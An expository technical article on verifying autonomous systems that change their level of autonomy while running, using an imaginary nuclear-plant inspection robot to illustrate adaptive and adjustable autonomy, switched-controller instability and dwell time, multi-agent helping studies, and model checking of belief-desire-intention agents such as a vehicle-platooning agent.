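# Verifying autonomous control systems that change their level of autonomy while running

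## What it means for a system to change its level of autonomy while it runs

Robots that inspect industrial plants, cars that keep to their lanes, pumps that dose insulin, and software agents that write and run code all do part of their work without a person. Some of these systems can also change how much they do alone while a job is under way. For example, a rover might cross uninteresting ground by itself, then hand control to an astronaut at the edge of a crater. To show beforehand that such a system is safe, one has to examine how it behaves at each level of autonomy and while it changes between levels.

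The *autonomy level* of a system is how much it may decide and do without a person, for a given task at a given time. The level depends on what the system is permitted to do, so a robot that could cross a room unaided still has a low level if it must wait for approval before each move. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats the level of a software agent as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can therefore have a high level if it is allowed to run all day unsupervised.

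ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, uses "autonomy" more narrowly. It reserves the word for a system "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal without external intervention" (quoted in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, 2024), a definition that very few working machines would meet.

Automation is an older and wider idea than autonomy. Sheridan, in *Automation*, counts as automation everything that machines and computers can do to perform people's tasks faster, more accurately or more efficiently. An autonomous system also responds to its circumstances. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, illustrate the difference with a toaster. An ordinary toaster heats for a fixed time whatever the bread, whereas an autonomous one would sense how brown the toast was and stop accordingly. Whether a system counts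 as autonomous also depends on its surroundings. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, class even an intelligent assembly-line robot as automated, because its makers control its environment so tightly that they can predict every decision it makes.

### One robot with four levels

Consider an inspection robot in a nuclear plant. Real ones exist; this one is imaginary. It is a small tracked vehicle with cameras, a radiation detector and an arm, and on every shift it visits a list of pumps and valves, reads the gauges and looks for leaks. It has four levels:

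1. A person drives it.
2. The robot proposes each action and waits for a person's approval.
3. The robot acts, and a person watches and can override it.
4. The robot acts alone.

The scheme comes from *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020), where it is part of a mathematical model of a robot that learns which level suits it. The paper calls the second level "verified autonomy", meaning only that a person has agreed to the action. This is different from verification in the engineering sense, which comes up below.

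### Who decides on the change

Several terms describe run-time changes in the level of autonomy, and most of them differ in who decides on the change. In *adaptive autonomy* the system decides when to change its level, while in *adjustable autonomy* a person does. In *mixed initiative* either can start a change, or they decide together.

Unlike the other terms, *sliding autonomy* mainly describes how finely control can be transferred between operator and system. In *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly*, Sellner, Heger and colleagues had three robots build a square frame from four beams and four connectors. A remote operator could take over one task, or one part of a task such as monitoring, while the robots kept the rest. This left open who decides when control moves, so they built two versions, one in which the operator stepped in only when the robots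 asked for help and another in which the operator could also step in at will. Both versions were nearly as fast as the robots working alone, and more reliable.

Researchers understand the term "adjustable autonomy" differently, which causes confusion. NASA researchers have used it for any change of level during operation, whether a person, another system or the machine itself makes the change. Sellner and colleagues avoided the term because they thought it suggested a level set before the job starts.

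In *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, Hardin and Goodrich (2009) compared three arrangements for deciding when robots change their level of autonomy. Volunteers supervised 200 simulated robots in a search for five people missing in a wilderness. Under adaptive autonomy, some of the robots automatically switched to a slower and finer search whenever the volunteer confirmed that an object had come from a missing person's backpack. Under adjustable autonomy, the volunteer ordered every switch. Under mixed initiative, robots could switch either automatically or on the volunteer's order.

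In the first experiment, with 12 volunteers, the three arrangements did not differ significantly in how many missing people the teams found. For the second, with 18 volunteers, Hardin and Goodrich slowed the robots and halved their chance of noticing an object, which made human judgement more useful. The arrangements then differed on most measures, and mixed initiative did best overall, so its advantage probably depends on how much the person can contribute. Hardin and Goodrich concede that the new settings match real searches less well. The experiment also measured the teams' performance, which does not show whether anyone could predict what a team would do next.

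### One shift in the plant

At 06:00 the inspection robot leaves its dock, operating at autonomy level 3. For forty minutes it reads gauges along the main pump hall while an operator in the control room watches the camera feed with a stop button within reach.

At 06:40 an alarm sounds on an unrelated cooling circuit, and the operator needs to attend to it. The rest of the hall is empty, and the robot has covered it every day for months. The operator raises the robot to level 4. Hardin and Goodrich call whatever determines when a switch happens a *trigger*. Here the trigger is a change in the operator's workload. This is adjustable autonomy because a person made the decision.

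At 07:25 the robot reaches a gallery where a maintenance crew put up scaffolding overnight. Its route planner fails three times to find a way through. After the third failure, a software rule lowers the robot to level 2, and it sends the control room a proposed path under the scaffold and waits. The robot's own diagnosis that it is making no progress triggers the change, which is adaptive because no person took part in it.

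The operator comes back and approves the path. At 07:50, on the far side, the camera shows liquid under a valve and the radiation count rises above its normal range. The software suggests that a person take the controls, the operator agrees, and the robot drops to level 1. A signal from the task itself triggers this change, and the software and the operator decide on it jointly, which is called mixed initiative. The change is also a *handover*, the passing of control between a system and a person (or between two systems). The operator now steers the tracks and the arm, but the robot still maps radiation doses unaided, so control has shifted for only some of the tasks.

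Hardin and Goodrich's list of triggers in earlier work includes workload, lack of progress, task signals and physiological signs of stress in the operator. Some designers measure these signs of stress directly.

### Where the levels came from

The practice of numbering levels of autonomy goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people and computers could share the work of running remote-controlled underwater vehicles and set out a scale of ten levels. At the lowest level, a person does the whole job. Midway up the scale, the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the highest level, the computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell anyone. Later scales, including the well-known one for road vehicles, descend from this one or resemble it.

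A scale of this kind does not imply that a machine will change levels during a job, but NASA's planning for crewed missions to Mars gave strong reasons for it to do so. *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, written in the late 1990s by Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, described a plan for 600 days on the surface. Each crew member would have one hour a day to monitor, maintain and repair all the equipment, whereas dozens of people on the ground watched the systems around the clock during space shuttle flights. A radio signal from Mars to Earth and back can take 40 minutes, so nobody on Earth could steer a rover on a long drive. The machines would therefore have to run themselves most of the time.

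These systems could not always run themselves, though. Crew members would need to switch off automatic control to change a filter or recalibrate a sensor, and would want to take over a rover's camera when it reached an interesting rock. Dorais and colleagues also argued that much of the cost of a fully autonomous system goes into handling situations it will rarely encounter, and that it is simpler to build one that can call a human operator for help.

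A system's "level" of autonomy can mean at least four things: how complex a command it can execute, how many of its subsystems it controls, when it will override a person, and how long it runs unattended. A rover could rank high on one of these and low on another.

### The dispute over a single scale

That last observation grew into a serious objection. In 2012 a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the military stop debating definitions of levels. The board argued that a mission is made of many functions that run at once and keep changing, and that each "can have a different allocation scheme to the human or computer". The following year, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues took up the recommendation in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* and added their own reasons.

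Critics of numbered autonomy levels mainly object that "autonomy" combines two properties. *Self-sufficiency* is a machine's ability to manage without help, and *self-directedness* is its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than self-directedness. A large team on Earth managed them closely because the consequences of a mistake would have been so serious. The danger arises when a machine has more freedom than ability. A single number cannot distinguish these two cases, and it isn't always clear which of two arrangements is more autonomous.

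A single autonomy level can't describe the inspection robot at 07:50, because a person is driving it while it maps radiation on its own. A display reading "level 1" would be wrong about the mapping, and one reading "level 4" would be badly wrong about the driving.

Some researchers have therefore given up fixed levels and instead describe who depends on whom. In *Failure Analysis for Adaptive Autonomous Agents using Petri Nets*, Frasheri, Trinh and colleagues gave each of three simulated agents a probability of asking for help and a probability of giving it. In the simulations with the longest average time between power failures, the share of tasks that the agents dropped rose from 39% to 46% when both probabilities increased.

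Levels of autonomy are best defended as permissions, not as measures of a machine. Goodrich and colleagues point out that Sheridan's scale takes the machine's capability for granted and specifies who may start, stop or interrupt an action. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, built a procedure on this reading for AI agents at ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate what an agent is able to do, which sets a ceiling. They then choose one of five allowed levels at or below it, according to the risk, who answers for the outcome, and whether anyone can undo the agent's actions. A coding agent that saves changes to a version-controlled repository may qualify for supervised action because someone can reverse the changes, but an agent that sends commands to a chemical process can't rely on its actions being reversible.

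Using levels as permissions is sensible, and it withstands most of Bradshaw and colleagues' objections if each permission names its task. That is why the definition at the start includes "for a given task at a given time". But writing down a permission does not enforce it. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, warns that the level a system shows in operation can be higher or lower than the one its designers stated.

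### What it means to verify such a system

*Verification* means showing that a system meets its stated requirements. For the inspection robot, one requirement might be that the arm never moves while a person is within two metres. *Validation* means checking whether the requirements were the right ones. The robot could meet every requirement and still miss leaks on the underside of pipes, because nobody had thought to require it to look for them.

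Engineers can verify a system by testing it or by *formal verification*, which applies mathematical proof or exhaustive computation to the program or to a model of it. Leahy and colleagues note that for many complex systems, only the model can feasibly be verified this way. In *model checking*, a computer searches every state the model can reach for one that violates a stated property. A simple model of the robot might record its level (four values), its position (200 places), whether the radio link works, and whether the arm is out. It would have at most 4 × 200 × 2 × 2 = 3,200 states, which a computer can search almost instantly. If the search finds a state at level 1 with no radio link, the designers have found a fault, and the search can also return the steps that led there. If it finds no such state, the property holds for the model, but whether it holds for the robot depends on what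 the model left out, such as scaffolding.

Every such result depends on certain conditions. The *operating envelope* is the set of conditions under which a system was designed and shown to work at a given autonomy level. Road-vehicle engineers call it the operational design domain. The inspection robot's envelope might cover only mapped, empty halls at level 4 but also include cluttered galleries at level 2. The scaffolding at 07:25 was outside the level 4 envelope but inside the level 2 envelope.

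Some safeguards work only while the system is running. A *run-time monitor* watches the system and reports when a stated property fails or is about to fail. Leahy and colleagues stress that a monitor cannot choose the remedy. It may detect that a vehicle's brakes have weakened, but something else has to decide whether to brake earlier or stop altogether. One remedy is a *fallback controller*, a simple and well-verified controller that takes over when the main one cannot be trusted. A *safety case* combines the proofs, tests and safeguards into a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

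*Predictability* is separate from all of these. It is how well a particular observer, whether designer, operator or another agent, can say in advance what the system will do, so the observer has to be stated. The programmer who wrote the three-failures rule could have predicted the change at 07:25, but a scaffolder standing in the gallery could not have.

How much evidence a function needs depends on the consequences of its failure. A function is *mission-critical* if its failure would lose the mission, and *life-critical* if its failure could kill someone. On a Mars base, control of the air supply is both. For the inspection robot, how critical a function is can change with the level of autonomy. While a person drives, the obstacle-detection software backs up the driver's own observation, but at level 4 it may be the only thing preventing the half-tonne robot from crushing a worker who has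 walked into the hall.

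## Why behaviour is harder to predict when the level can change

If a machine's autonomy level is fixed, an observer who knows how it behaves at that level can predict what it will do. Once the level can change, the observer also needs to know when it will change and what will be different afterwards. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between the trigger of an adaptation and its object, meaning the parameter, component, mode or task that the system alters. An observer can know one without the other. For example, at 07:25 the operator of the inspection robot might have known exactly what the robot does at level 2 without knowing that a third planning failure was about to switch it to that level.

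### More possible histories

Suppose the robot or its operator sets the level of autonomy at ten points in a two-hour shift. With four levels to choose from, there are four possible histories if the level stays the same throughout, but 4^10, or 1,048,576, if any level can follow any other. Running each history once would take about 239 years without a break, and would still test each change in a history at only one moment.

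In practice, rules exclude most of these histories. The robot changed level three times in the shift described earlier. If a shift could contain at most three changes, 10,480 histories would remain, or 1% of the total, and running them would still take more than two years.

These numbers are less of a problem for model checking, because a model checker searches states rather than listing histories. If the robot's next move depends only on its present state, the order in which it passed through the levels makes no difference, and searching the 3,200 states covers every history. But the robot remembers how many planning failures it has had, from zero to three, so a faithful model needs four versions of each state, or 12,800 states in total. A robot that remembered every level it had been through, and acted on that memory, could need hundreds of thousands of times as many states as the original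 model.

Even with a million possible histories, the right one can be easy to guess. If the level has a 99% chance of staying the same at each point, an operator who always expects no change will be right about the whole shift 91% of the time. The designer's job is harder, because a claim that the robot is safe must also cover the other 9%.

### Stable controllers that are unstable together

A change of level often replaces one controller with another. At level 1 the robot's tracks follow the operator's joystick, and at level 3 they follow a route planner. Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, set out a general model of systems that switch controllers in this way. In the model, a "higher process" picks which one of a fixed set of controllers is active at a time. Branicky allows that process to be a computer or a human operator, so the model covers both adaptive and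 adjustable autonomy.

A machine can go out of control when it switches between controllers, even if each controller is stable, meaning that it always brings the machine back to where it should be. The standard demonstration is an example that Branicky published in 1998, and later work such as *Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems* builds on it. TU Delft's lecture slides, *Modeling & Control of Hybrid Systems*, give the example with the numbers used here.

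For illustration, let x be how far the robot has strayed sideways from its line and y how far its heading is off. Both should be zero. The two controllers change these errors at the following rates:

- A1 = [−1 10; −100 −1], so x changes at the rate −x + 10y and y at the rate −100x − y.
- A2 = [−1 100; −10 −1], so x changes at the rate −x + 100y and y at the rate −10x − y.

On a graph of x against y, the error under either controller alone spirals in toward zero, making about five turns per time unit and shrinking in proportion to e^−t. The spiral is elliptical, √10 (about 3.16) times as wide as it is tall under A2 and √10 times as tall as it is wide under A1. Each controller therefore makes the error much larger during one quarter of a turn and brings it back down during the next.

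The robot could switch between the controllers, using A2 whenever x and y have the same sign and A1 whenever their signs differ. If the error starts at x = 0, y = 1, A2 carries it a quarter turn to x = 3.01, y = 0, which is the stretch of 3.16 less a little decay. The signs then differ, so A1 takes over and stretches the error along the other axis, to x = 0, y = −9.05. The next two quarter turns bring it to x = −27.2 and then to y = 82.0. In a fifth of a time unit, two stable controllers have multiplied the error by 82, because each switch comes just as the active controller was about to shrink it.

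If the controllers swap quadrants, the error shrinks to less than 1% of its starting size in the same fifth of a time unit. An observer who had tested both controllers thoroughly but did not know the switching rule could not predict whether the robot would settle on its line or run into the wall. The designer can predict either outcome, and can calculate the failure to three digits, because the equations and the sequence of switches together describe the system completely, as Branicky points out. An unstable system can therefore still be predictable to someone who knows its switching rule.

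Testing controllers one at a time can also make a system look unstable when it is not. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, note that careful switching between unstable controllers can produce a stable system. In an example from TU Delft, two controllers are each unstable alone but have a stable average, so the machine should be stable if it alternates between them fast enough.

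### Waiting between switches

When each controller is stable on its own, the remedy is to switch between them less often. Lin and Antsaklis explain that the growth occurs because frequent switches add energy that the system has no time to absorb. Engineers call the minimum time between two switches the *dwell time*.

In the example, running either controller for time t multiplies the error by at most √10 × e^−t. This factor is below 1 when t is longer than ln √10, or about 1.15 time units. If each controller always runs for longer than this before the next switch, the error is smaller at each switch than at the one before, whatever the order of the switches. The quadrant rule switched about every 0.05 time units, roughly 23 times as often as this condition allows.

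The threshold is almost exact for this pair of controllers. If a robot alternated between them every 1.142 time units, its error could still grow by a little under 1% per stay. Designers usually can't be this precise. According to *Graph-Based Minimum Dwell Time and Average Dwell Time Computations* (2014), no general method finds the shortest sufficient dwell time from the properties of the controllers, so a system may have to wait longer than necessary between switches.

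A compulsory wait between switches can be dangerous. If the robot has just risen to level 4 and a worker steps in front of it, it should not have to wait out a minimum stay before dropping to a lower level. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, showed that a system can remain stable despite occasional quick switches. Their condition limits the number of switches in any interval of length T to at most N₀ + T/τ, where τ is the *average dwell time* and N₀, the "chatter bound", allows for bursts. They proved that for stable linear controllers, a sufficiently long τ guarantees stability, however large N₀ is.

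For the pair above, an average of more than 1.15 time units between switches is enough for stability. With τ = 2 and N₀ = 3, the robot may switch up to eight times in ten time units, and three of those switches may come in quick succession. This rule therefore permits the full turn that multiplied the error by 82, which took only three switches. Stability guarantees that the error eventually dies away, but a robot in a narrow gallery may hit something before then, so a safety requirement has to limit how large the error gets.

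Designers can also slow the switching without a timer. Hespanha and Morse analysed a supervisor that changes controller only when another has recently performed better by a set margin, which is called hysteresis. They showed that the margin can be set so that switching is slow enough on average, even with noisy sensors. The robot might change autonomy levels in the same way, dropping to level 2 when its confidence in its map falls below 60% and returning to level 3 only when confidence passes 80%. A reading that hovers around 60% would then not flip it back and forth.

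Some sets of controllers need no limit on when they switch. This is true exactly when a single measure of error, much like energy, falls under every controller in the set. Control theorists call this measure a common Lyapunov function. Trying out many switching patterns is a poor substitute for finding one, because *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) shows that a system can be stable under every repeating pattern but not under every possible pattern. Proofs for practical machines do exist, however. In *Studies in Hybrid Systems*, Branicky (1995) proved that one kind of switching controller, typical of aircraft, is stable for a realistic set of cases. Engineers had previously checked it only by extensive simulation.

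The risk of this kind of instability depends on how often the level changes compared with how quickly the machine's motion settles. The inspection robot changed level three times in nearly two hours, and its steering settles in seconds, so the risk is small. The risk is much greater for a wheelchair or drone whose software passes control between a joystick and a collision-avoidance program many times a second.

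### Agents that lend each other autonomy

The plant might run several robots, which might change their autonomy by relying on one another. A robot that asks another for help with a task becomes less autonomous in that task, and its success then depends on the helper's state as well as its own.

Frasheri and colleagues built their simulation of three such agents as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place according to fixed rules. Each agent generated 100 tasks, and each task took 20 seconds. An agent that ran out of power dropped its task, recharged and started again. The average time between power failures ranged from 10 to 100 time units, in steps of ten. At each setting, the researchers ran the team with the basic willingness to ask for and give help, then again with one or both raised. The table shows four of the ten settings.

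| Average time between power failures | Tasks dropped, of 300: basic willingness | More willing to ask | More willing to give | More willing to do both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 284 | 288 | 293 | 295 |
| 50 | 188 | 202 | 215 | 208 |
| 90 | 121 | 134 | 147 | 151 |
| 100 | 118 | 127 | 139 | 137 |

Agents more willing to ask for and give help dropped more tasks at all ten settings of the average interval between failures. Frasheri and colleagues write in their abstract that the effect is strongest when agents fail often, but in their counts it is mostly larger when failures are rarer. The more willing agents dropped 11 more tasks when failures were most frequent and 30 more when the average interval was 90.

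Their explanation is that an agent that takes over a task may then ask for help with it. A task can pass from agent to agent without anyone finishing it, and an agent that has asked for help does nothing else until it gets a reply or gives up waiting. Agents affect each other even more in the model that Frasheri, Cürüklü and Ekström present in *Analysis of Perceived Helpfulness in Adaptive Autonomous Agent Populations*. An agent that accepts a request in this model abandons its current task for good, so an agent that asks for help can end a job it knew nothing about.

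The Petri-net study is weak evidence about predictability. Frasheri and colleagues report no repeat runs, and if tasks failed independently, chance alone could easily produce a difference of a dozen dropped tasks between two settings. The results point the same way in all ten settings, which is more convincing than the size of any one gap. The agents' willingness to ask for help or give it also stayed fixed during each run, although they decided afresh each time whether to do so. Like Hardin and Goodrich's experiment, the study measured performance, which can be bad even when behaviour is very predictable, as with a team that drops exactly half its tasks every time.

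A later simulation addresses the question more directly because it includes repeat runs. *Comparison Between Static and Dynamic Willingness to Interact in Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, by Frasheri, Cürüklü and Ekström, simulated 30 agents under 17 combinations of starting willingness, with ten runs for each. Willingness stayed fixed in one version, while in another each agent repeatedly raised or lowered its willingness from the latest value, according to its own success, the risks around it and how helpful others had been.

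In the easiest condition, agents with fixed willingness completed between 19% and 73% of the tasks they attempted, depending on their starting values. Agents that continually adjusted their willingness completed between 69% and 74%, whatever their starting values. An observer who did not know the starting values could therefore predict the adjusting team's overall result far better, but one who knew them could better predict the fixed team's, because it varied only about half as much from run to run.

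The comparison is confounded, because adapting agents always asked for help when they lacked something a task required, whereas fixed agents asked at random. The adapting team was also consistently poor in harder conditions, completing about 30% of its tasks when each agent had a 50% chance of lacking what it needed, compared with up to 53% for the fixed team. Still, the results count against any general claim that more adaptation means less predictability. Adaptation may not make it harder for a plant manager to predict how many gauges the team will read today, but a technician waiting for a particular robot at a valve has to know what all the others are doing to predict what that robot will do.

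Frasheri and colleagues observe that an exhaustive search of a Petri net's states suits only small nets, because the work grows steeply with the number of places and transitions. Each robot that joins the team adds places and transitions, so exhaustive search becomes less practical for the designer as the team grows.

### People's picture of the machine

Operators and bystanders rarely have equations or a simulation, so they predict a machine's behaviour from a mental model of it. That model can become outdated when the machine changes. Airline pilots, for example, have sometimes been baffled by what their cockpit automation was doing.

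The National Academies' *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making* presents the best-known argument that adaptable machines are harder to predict, which comes from Klein and colleagues (2004). People who work together plan their own actions by predicting what the others will do, so a machine that joins a team must be reasonably predictable and able to predict its teammates. Making the machine more adaptable can make it less predictable, because its teammates learned to predict its earlier behaviour. Klein and colleagues add that operators may respond by adapting less themselves. If a machine keeps adjusting to someone's working style, that person has little reason to build habits around its current behaviour.

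One proposed remedy is to make the machine's changes obvious, along with its goals, current state, limits and next action. This contradicts the common advice that good automation should go unnoticed. It also isn't easy to do well, since an alarm with a fixed threshold tends to sound too early or too late, and operators who hear too many early alarms may start ignoring them.

Klein and colleagues wrote only that adaptability *might* reduce predictability, and they based this on experience of human teams, not measurements. The inspection robot's shift shows why their caution was justified. The drop from level 4 to level 2 at 07:25 may well have surprised the operator, who was busy with a cooling circuit. Afterwards, though, the robot was more predictable to the operator than it had been before the change. It would not move without approval, so the operator could predict it almost perfectly,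 whereas a moment earlier the operator would have had to guess how its route planner would handle a pile of scaffolding.

The scaffolder in the gallery was worse off. At level 4 the robot responded to things the scaffolder could see, such as a gap between two poles, but at level 2 it stood still until someone in a distant room pressed a button. Unless a light or a sound signalled the change, the scaffolder could easily have mistaken a waiting robot for a broken one and stepped into its path.

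When the operator took the controls at 07:50, the designer could no longer predict what the robot would do. The designer could inspect the robot's program, but the robot's movements now depended on the operator's decisions. The operator now knew better than anyone where the robot was about to go. If the robot had learned when to change level instead of following a written rule, the designer might have been unable to predict the earlier changes either.

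### Policies

Written policies can restore some of the predictability that is lost when the level changes. A policy here is an explicit limit on what a machine may do, kept separate from the rest of its program so that people can read it and change it. For example, a policy might say "The arm stays folded unless a person is driving." Klein and colleagues argued that a machine becomes more predictable in the actions its policies cover. Someone who knows this policy can predict what the arm will do at levels 2, 3 and 4, though not what the tracks will do, without knowing which of those levels the robot is in.

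Policies can also govern the changes of level themselves. Suppose the robot may lower its own level but only a person may raise it. If nobody raises it during a shift, only 286 of the 1,048,576 possible histories remain, and an operator who left the robot at level 2 can be sure that it is not at level 4 now. The designer benefits too, because every automatic change now increases human control. This makes each change easier to predict but not necessarily safe, since the person may not be ready to take over.

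Only people who know the current policy benefit. Frasheri and colleagues describe Kaa, a system in which a central software agent can override and adjust the policies of other agents while they run, and involves a person only when it cannot reach a decision. If the inspection robot worked this way, a scaffolder who learned at the morning briefing that the arm stays folded might be relying on a rule that the software lifted an hour later.

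## The case for proving the decision-making before deployment

A written policy makes a robot predictable only if the robot's program follows it. Tests can show only that the program followed the policy in the cases tested. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, argue that for a machine's most important decisions, engineers can prove before deployment what the machine will choose in every situation it could believe itself to be in.

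The proposal depends on engineers separating the machine's high-level decisions from its control. One small program, called the *agent*, makes the choices that a driver or operator would otherwise make, and ordinary control software carries them out. The inspection robot's agent would decide which gauge to read next and when to change autonomy level, while the route planner and motor controllers drove the robot. Controllers work with continuous quantities such as speed, which have endlessly many possible values. The agent's choices usually depend only on whether a quantity has crossed a threshold, so the agent faces a limited number of distinct situations, and a computer can search them all.

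Changing the autonomy level is then one more choice the agent makes, though researchers have studied this kind of choice less than others. Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, put a similar agent at the centre of a machine that checks whether it is still within the limits of its safety certificate. They leave the transfer of responsibility between person and machine for later work.

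### Proving choices, not outcomes

The usual safety requirement is that nothing bad ever happens, written □¬bad, where □ means "at every moment from now on" and ¬ means "not". *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) replaces this with □B¬bad, where B means "the agent believes". The proof then covers the agent's choices given its beliefs, not the effects of those choices in the world.

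Nobody can model the world exactly, so a proof about outcomes has to rest on assumptions about floors, radios and people, which are often buried in the model. Those assumptions can be stated openly in a proof about the system's choices. The standard is also much the same as the one we use for people, whose conduct we call safe if they took account of what they knew and competently chose the safest option. Fisher, Dennis and Webster point out that safety arguments for aircraft usually assume that the pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe, but engineers can check whether an autonomous agent will do so.

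Proving that a robot follows rules about what it believes does not show that its beliefs are correct. If the scaffolder is behind a pole and the camera misses them, the robot can run them over without breaking any of these rules. Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept this limitation and treat the accuracy of the beliefs as a separate question that needs other methods. The separation helps engineers know after an accident whether to look for a fault in the rules or in the sensors, but the safety argument is incomplete until somebody measures how often the camera fails to see a person.

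### Beliefs, goals and plans

The agents in this research follow the *belief-desire-intention* model. "Belief" is only a technical term here for an entry in the agent's store of facts, such as "a person is near". Desires are the agent's long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. A separate program turns sensor readings into beliefs, for example by converting a fuel pressure reading into the belief that a thruster is broken.

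The researchers write their agents in Gwendolen, a programming language for writing agents. A Gwendolen program consists mostly of plans, each with a trigger, a guard and a body. The trigger is an event, such as a new belief or goal. The guard is a condition that must hold before the plan can run, and the body lists the steps to take. The agent repeatedly takes in new perceptions and messages, selects an intention, finds a plan that fits and carries out its next step.

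Four plans are enough to show how this might work for the inspection robot at levels 2 and 4:

1. When the robot comes to believe that a person is near, if it is at level 4, it drops to level 2.
2. When it has a goal to read a gauge, if it is at level 4, it drives there alone.
3. When it has a goal to read a gauge, if it is at level 2, it proposes the drive and waits for approval.
4. When the operator orders level 4, it goes to level 4.

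In a notation close to Gwendolen's, the first plan is `+person_near : {B level(4)} ← set_level(2)`.

The robot should never set off alone while it believes a person is near. In temporal logic, which adds operators such as □ to ordinary logic, the property is

□(D drive_alone → ¬B person_near),

where D means "the agent carries out this action" and the arrow means "only if".

### Checking the robot's rules

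*Program model checking* searches the program itself rather than a model of it. Dennis and colleagues use the checker AJPF, which runs the agent's code on a modified Java virtual machine.

The engineers first read the code to list every perception and message that could reach the agent. The inspection robot has three: a person is near, the operator orders level 4, and the operator approves a drive. Each may be present or absent, so there are eight combinations. Whenever the robot acts, its simulated surroundings supply one of the eight at random. The checker saves the state at each random choice, follows one branch, then returns to follow the others.

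Here it would find a violation quickly:

1. The robot is at level 2 when its camera detects a scaffolder. It now believes a person is near, but plan 1 does not run, because the robot is not at level 4.
2. The operator, who is busy with a cooling circuit, orders level 4, and plan 4 obeys.
3. The robot takes up its next gauge. Plan 2 sends it off alone, although it still believes that a person is near.

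The fault arises because plan 1 is triggered only when the robot comes to believe that a person is near, and not while it continues to believe it. Adding a guard to plan 4, so that the robot can't go to level 4 while it believes a person is near, would not be enough, because a second search would find another path to failure. If the robot is already at level 4 and notices a person just as it takes up its next gauge, plans 1 and 2 both apply, and the robot drives off alone if plan 2 runs first.

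Adding the same guard to plan 2 removes the violation, because no other plan contains the action and plan 2 now tests the belief first. Guarding plan 2 and leaving plan 4 unchanged would be enough for safety. But the operator could then raise the robot to level 4 while it is beside a person, and the robot would stand still because no plan would apply to its next gauge. Engineers check for this with a second kind of property, which requires that something good eventually happens.

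The repaired rules depend on the assumption that no new perception arrives between the test and the action. Dennis and colleagues make the same simplification in their satellite study, where reasoning takes no time and perceptions change only when the agent acts. The property also covers only the moment when the robot sets off. If a person steps in front of it while it is moving, another rule has to stop it, and a property requiring only that it "eventually" stops would still hold if stopping took a minute.

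### Faults that testing missed

Dennis and colleagues found real faults of this kind in an agent for controlling satellites. Its developers had not written it with verification in mind, but they had already tested it in simulation and on physical models of satellites. Using the checker, the researchers found that the agent had no suitable plan if a thruster was reported broken after it had already aborted a manoeuvre, or if a repaired thruster was reported broken again. As with the inspection robot, the information came at a moment the programmers had not considered.

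Earlier work at NASA suggests that the benefit of model checking depends on how much testing came first. *Towards Automatic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Simmons, Pecheur and Srinivasan, 2000) translated models from a spacecraft's fault-diagnosis software into a form a model checker could search. Engineers had already tested these models extensively, and the checker found only minor bugs. In less tested models of how two mobile robots moved, it found several significant bugs, including operating modes that the robots could never enter.

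Simmons and colleagues also warn that a reported path shows how a fault arises but not which step is to blame. An engineer reading the inspection robot's first path could reasonably blame plan 1, plan 4 or the operator.

Writing properties in logic can also expose faults in the requirements. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe an agent for an unmanned aircraft that had to follow British air regulations. One rule requires an aircraft to turn right if another aircraft approaches head-on, and a second rule requires it to make all turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise. In their logical form, the two rules conflict when an aircraft turning near an aerodrome meets another head-on.

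### Vehicles that join and leave a platoon

*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) is the most detailed of these studies to cover changes of autonomy level. It verifies the agent that manages joining and leaving a *platoon*, a line of vehicles that follow one another closely. A professional driver drives the first vehicle, and the others follow under automatic control.

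To join the middle of a platoon, a vehicle asks the leader for a place, and the leader tells the vehicle behind that place to open a gap of about 17 metres. When the leader agrees, the joining driver changes lane by hand. The agent then switches speed control to automatic, moves to within 20 metres of the vehicle in front, and switches steering to automatic. To leave, the vehicle waits for the leader's permission and for the gap to widen, and then returns speed and steering to the driver.

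Two of the proved properties are that if the agent never believes it has changed lane, it never makes speed control automatic, and that if it never believes the leader has let it leave, it never gives up automatic control. A vehicle that switched first and got permission afterwards would still satisfy these properties. Kamali and colleagues note that a stronger form, which forbids the switch until permission has come, is also available, but they print most properties in the weaker form for brevity. The order is essential in a handover, so the stronger form is the one to require.

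The model checker AJPF took about 12 hours to verify some of the agent's properties and could not handle timing or the whole platoon. The researchers therefore used a second model checker, Uppaal, which can check timing. In a platoon of a leader and three other vehicles, they checked that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds. Each timing and coordination check took less than three seconds because the Uppaal model left out the agents' internal reasoning.

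Kamali and colleagues proved that results from the agent check and the timing check can be combined. For the agent check, they replaced the timed surroundings with untimed ones, so that a reply due within three seconds might come after any delay. The untimed surroundings allow everything that could really happen and more, so an agent that never misbehaves in them never misbehaves under the real timing either. For the timing check, they replaced each agent with a simple model of its inputs and outputs, which they built by hand. The theorem requires that this model match the agent's timing and that no property mix beliefs with deadlines, as "the agent believes within five seconds that it has permission" would.

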